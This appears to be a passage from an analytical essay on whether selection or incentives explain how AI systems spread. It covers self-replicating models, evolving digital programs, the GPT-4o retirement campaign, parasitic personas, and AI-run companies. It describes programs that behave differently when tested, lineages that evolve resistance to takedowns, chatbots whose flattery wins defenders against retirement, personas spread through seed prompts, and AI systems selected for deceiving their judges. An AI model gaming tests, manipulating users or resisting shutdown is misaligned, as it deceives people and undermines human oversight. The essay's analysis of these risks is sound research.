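Designers of nanodevices, here meaning tiny machines that build copies of themselves, could encrypt the building instructions so that one altered bit would scramble the whole text. A copying error would then produce a useless device instead of a slightly different one. With no variation in the inherited instructions, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, so there is no selection among them, however much the devices compete.

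Yudkowsky allows that some assembly errors might pass from device to device outside the instructions, but he expects their effects to be tiny. In his example, an ordinary device copies itself every 1,000 seconds and an altered one every 999.99999. If both kinds kept doubling at those intervals, the altered kind would take about 21,000 years to grow from 1% to half of the population, but the devices would run out of atoms to build with almost immediately. He says complex adaptations can evolve only with large and lasting differences in both traits and reproduction, faithful inheritance over many generations, and frequent births.

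A lineage of AI systems that copies its weights file exactly lacks the variation that selection requires. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the artificial life researcher Arend Hintze (2026) also counts copying a weights file as replication that cannot evolve. Even Müller and colleagues, who want immediate regulation, say that the self-copying seen so far is not a product of evolution, though they think it makes evolution possible.

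The objection does not rule out all selection, because variation can exist from the start. If people release several models with different instructions, takedowns will remove some faster than others, and exact copying will then preserve the survivors' advantages. The variant in the example spread without any mutation. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, imagining self-copying machines with a separate circuit that stops them. If one machine's offspring lacked the circuit, they could overrun everything in a single step of selection, without any new complex machinery.

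But sorting existing variants ends once the best one has replaced the rest. Until a new variant appears, every copy has the same weaknesses, so a countermeasure that works on one should work on all of them.

Exact copying also preserves part of the incentive explanation. If a company trained a model to be polite because customers pay for politeness, every exact copy will be just as polite, including copies on machines the company doesn't know about. The company's incentives still explain the copies' traits, though they no longer explain the number of copies.

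### Variation that AI systems supply themselves

Unlike Yudkowsky's nanodevices, AI can write software, including its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine already passes useful changes from one agent to the next by changing the program around the model, while the model itself stays fixed. A self-copying lineage might do the same without human supervision. Whether this answers the objection depends on how often the changes break something.

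In the earlier example, each copy makes 0.20 new copies per week and faces a takedown rate of 0.15. If a share $L$ of the new copies doesn't work because of a faulty change, the lineage grows only when

$$0.20(1 - L) > 0.15$$

which means that $L$ must stay below 25%. Changing itself carelessly could therefore kill a lineage that would have survived by copying itself exactly.

In the simplest replicator from Hintze's experiments, a small language model writes out a text that is also a program, and running the program trains a new model to write out the same text. Errors in the text are mutations. Of 60 offspring over three generations, 43 were exact copies and the other 17 had mutations, all of them lethal. This 28% loss is slightly too high for the invented population above.

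Less fragile versions did evolve. Hintze added lines to the text that controlled how the model trained, so that a mutation could alter the training without breaking the program. He started a population of 100 from a replicator that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time, and gave each member the same amount of computing for training itself and producing offspring. Within 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies, mostly because two mutations spread through the population.

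Hintze then let the weights themselves mutate. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights with small random changes, and he ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, selecting for skill at a simple game. The survivors improved only slightly, from getting 50% of the trials right to between 57% and 60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated. Another 12 survived because they stopped mutating. In each of them, the same two-character change had turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the program ignores.

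The reply that AI can supply its own variation faces a serious difficulty. Most changes do harm, so selection tends to favour the copies that change least. Organisms can't reduce their mutations to zero, but software can, and then it no longer adapts. But these populations didn't face defenders who kept improving their methods. If people learned to remove a lineage of exact copies, it would disappear however well it had done before, and only lineages that still varied would have a chance of surviving.

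Random changes to the whole system are also a poor model of what a capable AI agent would do. In another of Hintze's experiments, the replicator varied only the 64 letters encoding its strategy for the same game and left the copying machinery mostly alone. It reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip. An agent that could write and test software might direct its changes even more precisely. However, Qu and colleagues consider reliable self-modification an unsolved problem, because attempted improvements can damage existing abilities.

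Hintze thinks the remaining route for large models is to copy the weights and then train the copy further on a text that the lineage inherits and varies, but he did not test this. A simpler route could leave the weights unchanged. In Zhou and Freeman's study, as Nolan reports, small models left notes for the copies that came after them. The first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and later generations up to 84%. Passing on what a copy has learned belongs to the last term of the Price equation, not to selection, as did the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks. But if copies left different notes and the copies with better notes copied themselves more, selection among the notes would begin, even with identical weights.

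If the changes are deliberate, most of the adaptation will come from the AI system's own design work, just as most of what makes a corporation effective comes from its managers. Selection would then only remove the designs that failed. Whether the changes are deliberate or random hardly matters for the incentive restatement, because a human's payoffs explain a design that an AI system made for itself no better than they explain a lucky mutation.

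#### What becomes of the traits people put in

A reader of Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails. AI that escaped after years of selection for docility might likewise stay fairly docile.

Hintze's results suggest that whether a lineage stays docile depends on how accurately it copies itself. One of his lineages carried 100 facts that had no effect on its reproduction. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of the lines that stored them, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions. Another lineage carried a short story, which lost its title and whole passages, and because the text was shorter, later copies took fewer resources to make. A lineage of exact copies would keep its docility, but one whose copies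 vary might lose it, slowly if docility makes no difference to copying and faster if it gets in the way.

### Selection without a goal

Hintze chose the game his replicators played, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers chose its benchmarks. Two other computer experiments come closer to selection that no one directs. The older is Tierra, in which parasites evolved among self-copying programs. No score determines which programs survive. According to Boudry, Tierra also produced deception, arms races and selection that depends on how common a type is, as when parasites flourish only while hosts are plentiful.

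Tierra's creator, Thomas Ray, wrote its first self-copying program by hand. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began without one, filling a simulated world with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. When two programs meet, the computer joins their code, runs it and splits the result in two again. The system has no built-in copying step, so copying happens only if the code, when it runs, writes one program over the other.

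The researchers also gave the programs arithmetic problems. A program that evaluated a formula correctly had a 100% chance of being allowed to interact, minus a small penalty for running slowly, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Programs that copied themselves emerged reliably. The first successful type used all 32 bytes for copying, leaving no room for arithmetic. As it spread, the number of solved problems fell, even though the researchers were rewarding solutions. Programs that could do arithmetic but not copy themselves were overwritten.

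Later a more compact type took over, which needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest for sums. When Cicala and colleagues removed the reward for solving problems, the compact type still replaced the older one, though more slowly. It did so because it survived random mutations better. Human preferences don't explain that result, since the researchers had stopped rewarding anything.

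In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to distinguish the arithmetic test from an ordinary meeting and to stop early only during the test. They could do this because one number in the simulated processor happened to differ between the two situations. The researchers had penalised slow running in the test, which made these programs faster there but not in ordinary meetings.

Both experiments are very different from a language model running on someone's television box. The programs in the soup are 32 bytes long, the system supplies the mutations, and runs normally last a million rounds. When Cicala and colleagues removed the most convenient copying instruction, a more complicated type of replicator took over consistently only with the reward for sums in place. The experiments show that selection can occur without anyone choosing a goal, but they don't show how quickly it would act on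 AI systems that are large, costly to run and hard to alter without damage.

Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system copied the programs, so the programs no longer had to copy themselves. This version solved more of the difficult problems. People who want useful work out of software seem to do better when they keep control of its copying, which gives AI developers a commercial reason to keep that control.

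### Containment and resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that trying to contain an evolving AI lineage would make it harder to contain, unless the control were completely effective. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that an imperfect measure is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it puts the strongest pressure on the organism to get round it. Widespread use of antibiotics produced resistant bacteria in this way, and they expect imperfect control of evolvable AI to produce AI that is harder to control.

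The worked example shows the mechanism, but "bound to" is too strong, because resistance spreads only if some copy has it before the population disappears. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary copies face a takedown rate of 0.25 and reproduce at a rate of 0.20. The population will make about 4,000 more copies before it dies out. Suppose also that each new copy has a small chance of being a resistant variant with a takedown rate of 0.15. A single copy with that rate founds a lasting lineage only a quarter of the time. If one new copy in 1,000 is resistant, the chance that resistance takes hold is about 63%. If one in 100,000 is resistant, the chance is about 1%, and with exact copying it is zero.

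Taking down more copies and starting earlier also helps. At a takedown rate of 0.40 for ordinary copies, the population makes only about 1,000 more copies, and with one in 1,000 resistant, the chance of resistance falls from 63% to about 22%. So more takedowns by the same method reduce the danger before a resistant variant exists, but once one does, they help it replace the ordinary copies faster. Smallpox, which Boudry mentions as the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone.

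Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to stamp out completely, because each attempt would favour the copies that survived it, but he denies that this would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses are the closest existing comparison, and some of them alter their own code. A new virus may have the advantage for a while, but defenders update their protection long before it reaches every computer. Viruses and defenders have competed for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Boudry expects people to use docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones, and he thinks feral AI would threaten human existence only if it improved so fast that nobody had time to respond.

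The history of computer viruses is good evidence that defenders don't need to end a threat permanently. In the example, they would need only to notice the variant and find a method that works on it before there were too many copies to manage. If they use AI systems to look for it, human buyers will choose those systems, and how much the buyers are willing to pay will influence the takedown rate.

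The comparison is also weaker because most computer viruses never mutate, as Boudry and Friederich themselves observed when they called them marginal cases of evolution. People write the new versions, usually for money or on behalf of a government, so human incentives have largely shaped the history of viruses. Police can arrest an author, and a criminal may give up when an attack stops making money. A lineage that revised itself would not need an author, and Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malicious software, to be able to work out unfamiliar devices on its own. Decades of defending against human authors therefore provide only indirect evidence about how quickly defenders would have to respond to such a replicator.

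## AI systems that spread by winning human supporters

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a character argues in a treatise that machines could have a reproductive system even though people have to make them. Red clover can't reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, he points out, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people might be part of the machines'. An AI system that spread this way would have people helping it, whereas an AI lineage that copies itself onto strangers' devices has to outlast everyone who tries to remove it.

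A bee visits clover because it wants to feed, and the treatise likewise attributes the rise of machines to a preference people already had for material over spiritual interests. Both explanations can be restated well in terms of incentives. But months of conversation might change what a person wants, and someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year may want to keep it for reasons that didn't exist before the first night.

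### How a user becomes a patron

A patron is a person or organisation that keeps an AI system running, or spreads it, because the system has won their support. When people control copying, an AI system's traits normally affect the number of copies through what people observe. Patronage adds another path:

$$\text{trait} \rightarrow \text{what people want, believe or depend on} \rightarrow \text{their decision} \rightarrow \text{number of copies}$$

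Different things would end support that rests on a want, a belief or dependence. A user who has grown attached to a warm chatbot may still want it after learning everything about how it works. A user who believes that a chatbot is conscious and suffering may want the same things as anyone else, and would stop helping it if they stopped believing this. A designer who has built a working routine around one model's quirks would find it hard to switch models, but a good enough replacement would remove that difficulty.

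Human support leads to natural selection only if later systems inherit the traits that won it. A company can build a popular manner into its next model, or users can carry a prompt from one model to another. Text that users post online can also end up in the training data of later models. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel mentions a subtler route that Anthropic researchers found, in which one model's preference for owls was transferred to another through training data made up only of numbers.

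### The campaign for GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of an AI system winning human supporters. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it and OpenAI removed it from the menu. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

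Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from nine days of that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users.

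The larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was as good. Only 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. (GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, did the classifying.) *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tests users' complaints about the newer models, suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai's and Wu's figures fit a mixture better, since many users complained about lost work or about having no say.

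VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a "loyalty loop". OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on human ratings, which rewarded responses that people found gratifying. People used the model more when it pleased them, and the more they used it, the more likely they were to defend it. From the outside, GPT-4o seemed to be defending itself through its users. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" took users' campaign against the model's retirement as evidence that it was unsafe, because the campaign showed how well the model catered to them.

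The campaign to keep GPT-4o failed the second time. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, petitioners objected that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and OpenAI had not responded.

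#### What the campaign changed

The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI also states that users' feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which is some evidence of inheritance. If a trait that won supporters did pass to later models, it passed because OpenAI's staff decided to please their customers. That process is close to Darwin's unconscious selection, and incentives explain it well.

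It is much harder to show that winning supporters helps a model last. GPT-4.1 had no comparable following, yet it left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. OpenAI also lists the same closing date, 14 January 2027, for GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on its separate service for software developers. GPT-4o is older and will have lasted longer, but that may be because it was the default for over a year. A warmer personality did not protect GPT-5.1 either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that it left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

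### Personas that users pass on

Supporters can also spread a persona, a character that a model adopts in conversation, without access to the model's weights. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. She described a pattern that she had hardly seen before January 2025 and that became common in April. Most cases began with GPT-4o.

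Typically, a user reported that their chatbot had "awakened", then began posting long statements on its behalf, full of spirals and talk of AI consciousness. Many users then shared what Lopez calls seeds, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds, and they worked about half the time, even on GPT-5. Users also made "spores", files that describe a particular persona in enough detail to re-create it later or on another company's model. Some wrote manifestos with the stated purpose of getting these ideas into the training data of future models.

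Lopez saw activity fall in August 2025, probably because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. She considers most of the personas parasitic because they reinforce a user's false beliefs in ways that also produce more such personas. She does not think this has to be deliberate. She thinks the models most likely found a self-perpetuating pattern by accident, though many cases look to her like the deliberate work of an agent.

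Her essay documents that people posted seeds and that seeds can work. For selection to act on seeds, some would also have to spread further than others because of what they contain, and the personas they produce would have to resemble the originals. Lopez has no counts that would show this. She also observes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that users were upset to find that other people had "their" insights, which suggests that copying played a small part. Thousands of people using the same model could get similar text from it without sharing any seeds.

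#### Beliefs as an explanation

A reader objected in the comments that Lopez had left out why people post odd texts on Reddit. If they believe that a new kind of mind is in trouble, the reader argued, they are acting out of misguided altruism. The reader compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes the Bible as a text that infects people and never mentions what Christians believe. Another reader answered that the claims would spread whether or not they were true. The first agreed that their truth hardly mattered, but replied that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people pass them on.

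The first reader is right about prediction, and the objection restates the incentive explanation with beliefs added. People act on ordinary motives, such as kindness and curiosity, and their beliefs direct those motives towards the persona. But the persona supplied much of what they believe. Lopez replied that many users were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. They resemble the firm whose own agent deceives it, since their motives explain why they help but not why they help this particular persona. Facts can still help such people recover. Lopez found that users most often did so after a lie too blatant to believe.

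#### What a parasite would predict

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that if the comparison with parasites is correct, what spreads is an underlying pattern of information, or meme, and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be friendly and sincere while the pattern behind it spreads at its users' expense, and judging the persona by how nice it seems would not reveal this.

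Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it spreads. A parasite that needs a long relationship with its host does badly if it disables the host, so Douglas expects personas in private, lasting relationships to do relatively little harm. A persona that spreads by getting people to post in public needs them to function only long enough to post. One that spreads through training data needs them only until they have uploaded the text. If AI systems pass a pattern directly to one another, there is no longer any selection against harming people.

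Douglas predicted that distinct strains would develop for the different routes, and that useful features, such as asking for continuity or for AI rights, would persist while decorative ones, such as spirals, changed. He wrote that if the personas all still looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. He lists several reasons the comparison might fail: users can mix prompts freely, so strains may not stay distinct; companies replace the underlying models every few months; and people control the training. Companies could filter such material out of their training data, as both he and Lopez recommend, which would close one route of inheritance even if no user changed their mind.

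#### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, an AI account that Andy Ayrey launched on the social network X in 2024, attracted financial support. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin that summer. In October an anonymous person issued a meme coin based on the account's running jokes. The account promoted the coin, and within weeks its total market value reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

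The gift and the coin are documented, but they show little about selection because there was only one account, which Ayrey built and ran. Buyers of the coin mostly hoped to resell it at a profit, like the speculators who funded the Spore.fun agents. Many people then launched AI accounts with their own coins. This could count as a trait leaving copies, but people who imitate a profitable project are following a plain incentive. Truth Terminal shows that an entertaining persona can attract money without selling anything useful, but it doesn't show whether the persona changed what anyone wanted.

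### Poodles, sugar beet and cannabis

Boudry would call the idea of manipulation redundant when AI systems spread by winning human supporters. He says the same about poodles, and about the sugar beet and cannabis that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited against him. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes another of their examples, the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The virus is far simpler than the animals it infects, so manipulation doesn't require superior intelligence.

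Sugar beet fits Boudry's account, because people liked sweetness long before anyone bred the plant. Cannabis fits less well, because regular users build up tolerance and some become dependent, so the demand for stronger cannabis comes partly from earlier use. Rabies is too strong a comparison for either crop, because growers and buyers make choices, while an infected dog doesn't choose to spread the virus.

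Boudry argues that the purposes behind an addictive product, such as cigarettes, are those of its makers. This is only partly convincing for GPT-4o. OpenAI's wish for satisfied customers explains why the model was pleasing. But in April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and the August campaign upset its plans, so it is hard to say that the campaign served OpenAI's purposes. The seeds that Lopez describes may have no manufacturer, only users who believe they are helping.

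It is also easy to suspect manipulation in too many cases. bturtel wonders whether AI has already begun to nudge people into building more data centres. Technology companies expect to make money from those data centres, which is enough to explain why they build them, so Boudry's charge of redundancy is fair in this case.

### When the product changes the buyer

A small calculation shows what changing preferences add. Suppose that people choose every year between a plain assistant and a warm one, and that 40% of the plain assistant's users choose the warm one for the coming year. If using the warm assistant had no effect on anyone's taste, 40% of its own users would choose it again, and its share would stay at 40%. Now suppose that a year with the warm assistant makes people fond of it, so that 90% of its users choose it again. If its share this year is $b$, its share next year is

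$$b' = 0.4(1-b) + 0.9b$$

which settles at $b = 0.8$. The warm assistant ends up with 80% of the market, although most people who haven't just spent a year with it would choose the other one.

Everyone in this example gets what they want at the time, so incentives correctly describe each choice. But incentives alone don't explain why the assistant's share is 80% when it would otherwise be 40%. We also need to know how its warmth affects users, which is a fact about the assistant. A tax on the warm assistant would reduce its share, so the example passes the test of whether changing human payoffs would change which variants spread. But some of those payoffs exist only because people used the assistant.

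Economists have dealt with such products for decades. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave each consumer a stock of past use, $S$, which grows with consumption $c$ and fades at a rate $\delta$:

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)S_t + c_t$$

The consumer's benefit in each period depends on both $c$ and $S$. With an addictive good, a larger stock makes further use more attractive, so people who have used a lot go on to use more. The formula for the benefit never changes, so in this model an apparent change in taste comes from a fixed taste and a growing stock.

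The best available defence of the incentive restatement treats attachment to a chatbot as a stock that builds up with conversation, while the user's preferences stay constant. This works as a description, but the formula still includes the AI system's influence, because how quickly the stock grows and how much it adds to the appeal of the next conversation depend on how the chatbot talks. Becker and Murphy also assume that consumers foresee this effect and allow for it, which seems unlikely for someone who opened ChatGPT for help with an essay.

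Advertising can change people's preferences, which raises the question of which ones to count. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman, in *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), judged the results of advertising by people's tastes both before and after it. The warm assistant does poorly by the first standard and well by the second. Anyone who claims that an AI system spread "because people wanted it" should therefore say whether they wanted it before or after it changed their preferences. Advertisers, though, wanted sales all along and paid for the change, so an incentive explanation can be restated in terms of their incentives. The same is true when a company deliberately trains a chatbot to be hard to leave. But there is nobody whose incentives the explanation can cite if users become attached by accident, or if their attachment keeps in service a model that its owner would prefer to retire.

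It is uncertain how much AI systems change people's preferences in practice. Neither Lai nor Wu measured what users wanted before they used GPT-4o, so some may have found a chatbot that suited preferences they already had. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by randomly assigning people to a warm or a plain assistant for some months and then measuring what they would pay to keep it.

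### How many supporters are enough

The number of human supporters an AI system needs depends on who holds its weights. GPT-4o had the most devoted following of any model. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users used it each day, but that was still hundreds of thousands of people. They couldn't keep it in ChatGPT because OpenAI held the only copies and still controlled whether the model spread.

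In July 2026, 量子位 reports, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. The coalition argued that OpenAI itself had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. If OpenAI agreed, one person with enough hardware could keep the model running, and OpenAI could never retire it again. Failing that, the coalition wants OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights. Anthropic made such a promise in November 2025, covering every model it has released for as long as the company exists. A stored model can't win new supporters because nobody can use it, but a later patron could switch it back on.

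## Incentive analysis with AI systems as the decision-makers

When a self-funding agent buys copies of itself, no person's payoff explains the purchase, but an economist could answer that the agent's payoff does. If AI systems make the decisions, the analysis should include them as players with their own aims, information and budgets. The explanation would then be about the AI systems' incentives instead of people's, and it might not need natural selection.

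Some economists already model AI systems as decision-makers. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) observe in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that economics has usually treated AI as a technology that changes people's payoffs by cutting costs or improving information. They think it is increasingly useful to model AI itself as an economic agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey open questions about how AI agents might deal with people and with one another, and what institutions markets with AI agents would need.

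An AI system counts as a player if it acts in ways that tend to bring about some result, and acts differently when the drawbacks of its options change. It doesn't need feelings, and words like "aim" and "want" refer here only to this pattern of behavior.

### Humans and machines on the same terms

The economist Anton Korinek made an early attempt at a full theory in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018). He imagines an observer from another galaxy who sees people constantly checking small black boxes and can't tell whether the people or the boxes are in charge. Standard economics assumes that humans are agents, who consume, work and have preferences, and that machines are objects, which absorb investment and supply services according to their technology.

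Korinek describes both in the same way. Each kind of entity absorbs spending, which it uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself. It supplies labour or other services, and it behaves as if it had preferences. Its numbers change according to a growth function $G$:

$$N^i_{t+1} = G^i(\cdot)\,N^i_t$$

Here $N^i_t$ is the number of entities of kind $i$ at time $t$, and $i$ is $h$ for humans or $m$ for machines. The two populations share everything the economy produces:

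$$X^h + X^m = Y = F(A^hL^h,\;A^mL^m,\;T)$$

$X$ is the spending each population absorbs, $L$ is the labour it supplies and $A$ is its productivity. $T$ is something nobody can make more of, such as land.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each machine uses 4 units of output a year. If it produces 3, each additional machine leaves 1 unit less for people. If it produces 6, each additional machine creates a surplus of 2 units. Korinek describes unproductive machines as competing with people for resources and more productive ones as symbiotic. But people receive the surplus only if they have a claim on it. Machines that kept it could use it to multiply.

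Who gets the surplus depends on who commands resources. Under ordinary property rights, machines could accumulate wealth because they are more productive or more patient than people. They could also take resources outside the market, as computer viruses do. Korinek concludes that an economy consisting only of machines is feasible. The danger to people is that a growing machine population would compete with them for land and energy, which are in fixed supply. He lists three possible policies: giving humans a regular subsistence income, reserving property rights for them, and steering technological progress.

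Incentive analysis can therefore apply even after humans lose all control, because a machine-only economy would still have budgets and choices to analyse. But treating AI systems as players did not remove the evolutionary part of Korinek's theory. His framework also contains a growth function, which determines how many entities of each kind there will be next year. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he says he is proposing "an evolutionary view of humanity and AI".

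### Companies run by AI systems

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) apply the same idea to liability. They argue that a fine deters an AI system only if it falls on whatever has the aims behind the system's actions. They compare the problem to identical twins, one of whom is always blamed for what the other does. If the twin who misbehaves doesn't care about her sister, punishment will never change her behaviour. AI systems are harder to tell apart than twins because they copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish when a task is done.

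The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Arbel and colleagues expect incentives to organise it roughly as follows.

1. The owner gives a managing AI system a digital key. In law, the company has acted only if the action carries its digital credentials.
2. Whatever the manager aims at, it needs money and computing power, and the company holds both.
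3. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as a right to spend up to 100 dollars.
4. If one of them misuses a permission, the manager has no legal remedy. It therefore gives broad powers only to systems that it expects to share its aims.
5. Fines and damages reduce what the company can spend on those aims, so the manager has a reason to obey the law even if it doesn't value obedience.

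In one example, one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another copy is told to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key. It might let the Copenhagen copy compare prices for a car to the airport, and give it more permissions as trust grows.

Managers will sometimes misjudge other systems, and Arbel and colleagues write that "when incentives fail, selection takes over." If a manager gives full powers to a system with rival aims, each will rush to spend the company's money before the other can. The company then can no longer afford the computing power its managers run on. The companies that survive are those in which the systems with power happen to share aims.

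Here, "incentives fail" means only that the manager lacked the information to choose its colleagues well, though it had every reason to do so. Human payoffs play no part in this. The selection that follows resembles Alchian's selection among firms, and it favours companies with coherent aims, whether honest or criminal.

Elsewhere in the paper, though, selection does act on AI systems' aims. Arbel and colleagues expect systems that care about their own company to run it more efficiently, so that these companies outcompete others and such aims become more common. They welcome this because a company's survival has a clear legal definition, which would make it easier to test whether AI systems resist shutdown. But the same competition could also favour AI systems that aim for their company's survival, which is close to what Hendrycks fears.

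Human incentives still have some effect in this scheme. An owner who dislikes how the AI managers use the money can take it out as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful companies might prefer to let the managers spend a share on their own aims, as a kind of salary. This assumes that AI systems operate through registered companies. They recommend eventually making registration compulsory, because some customers and sellers would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

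### Planning instead of blind selection

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems outside human control could direct their own evolution. A system that understood itself could choose which features to develop or discard, as a breeder does. They see no reason to expect its selection to be blinder than selection by humans. They ask why AI systems far more intelligent than people would submit to a "bumbling process" when they could design their own improvements.

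Boudry and Friederich also argue that human intelligence has reduced the role of natural selection, which was once the only process on Earth that could produce complex adaptations. Since the industrial revolution, people in rich countries have largely escaped the high birth and death rates that drive it. They also deliberately modify crops and livestock, and codify laws and languages that once changed without a plan. Boudry and Friederich infer that a greater intelligence should reduce the role of natural selection further, though they call this speculative.

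The argument is a good answer to the prediction that escaped AI systems will acquire animal-like instincts through a long series of lucky mutations, because a capable system would probably change itself deliberately well before that happened. The trend is less convincing evidence. People control the breeding of cattle, which can't outcompete them, but nobody controls which human societies grow. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can produce results that no participant intended, even though every firm plans. Similarly, a lineage of AI systems that plans its own changes still doesn't control whether a rival lineage will outgrow it.

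#### Harris's model of self-designing AI

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris has built a mathematical model in which the variation is designed and selection still occurs. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program designs its successors, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, then

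$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn}\,f_n\,y_n(t)$$

The probability $Q_{mn}$ that program $n$ designs program $m$ as its successor depends only on how program $n$ works. The fitness $f_n$ is the computing power that people allocate to program $n$'s descendants. In this model, AI systems design their successors while humans control reproduction.

Self-design does not guarantee progress. A chain of programs in which each one designs a less fit successor is possible in the model, and its fitness can fall towards zero. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent:

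$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

$Z_n(s)$ is the total amount of program $n$'s descendants after $s$ generations, so $g_n$ is the average factor by which they multiply per generation over the long run. Harris proves that if a population consists of two groups and one has a higher long-run growth factor than the other, its share approaches 100%. (The proof allows for growth that never settles down, by requiring that the first group's lowest long-run rate exceed the second's highest.)

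Because the exponent measures long-run growth, a lineage can do better by giving up growth in the short term. Suppose one lineage grows by 10% a month. A second, equally large at the start, doesn't grow at all for two years while it redesigns itself, and then grows by 12% a month. The second overtakes the first about 151 months after the start. Selection between lineages thus favors good planning, at least when the plans are for growth. Lineages that plan ahead are still subject to selection, because their plans are among the traits on which they differ.

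Harris finds that fitness rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on makes only exact copies of itself. Locked copies keep a successful design from disappearing when its successors turn out worse. An AI system that made exact copies of itself to protect its aims from change would have the same effect. It would preserve those aims, and it would also give selection a stable set of types to act on.

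The model also shows how human choices can produce deception that humans don't want. Suppose people allocate computing power by judging AI systems, and a system's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its skill at deceiving the judges. If the two traits also evolve independently, both approach their maximum. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests instead. AI systems might still learn to cheat on the tests, but they would get no specific reward for deceiving people.

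Harris describes his model as extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or respond to what rivals and people do. Planners would need these abilities to avoid a race, so the model describes planners that don't coordinate.

#### Control over the whole population

In *The future of human evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes scenarios in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to modify the "fitness function" of future intelligent life, meaning the rule that determines which traits lead to more descendants.

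Lineages would still differ under such a policy, but their differences would no longer affect how much each one grows, or would affect it only in ways the controller chose. Whether the controller is a human institution or an AI system, its aims would explain which lineages spread, and incentive analysis would work again with a single important player. Boudry and Friederich's picture of AI systems as masters of their own fate fits this case best. With many independent planners, each controls only its own lineage.

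### Which choosers remain

Incentive analysis starts from the players' aims and works out their choices. It doesn't usually ask why those aims are common among the players.

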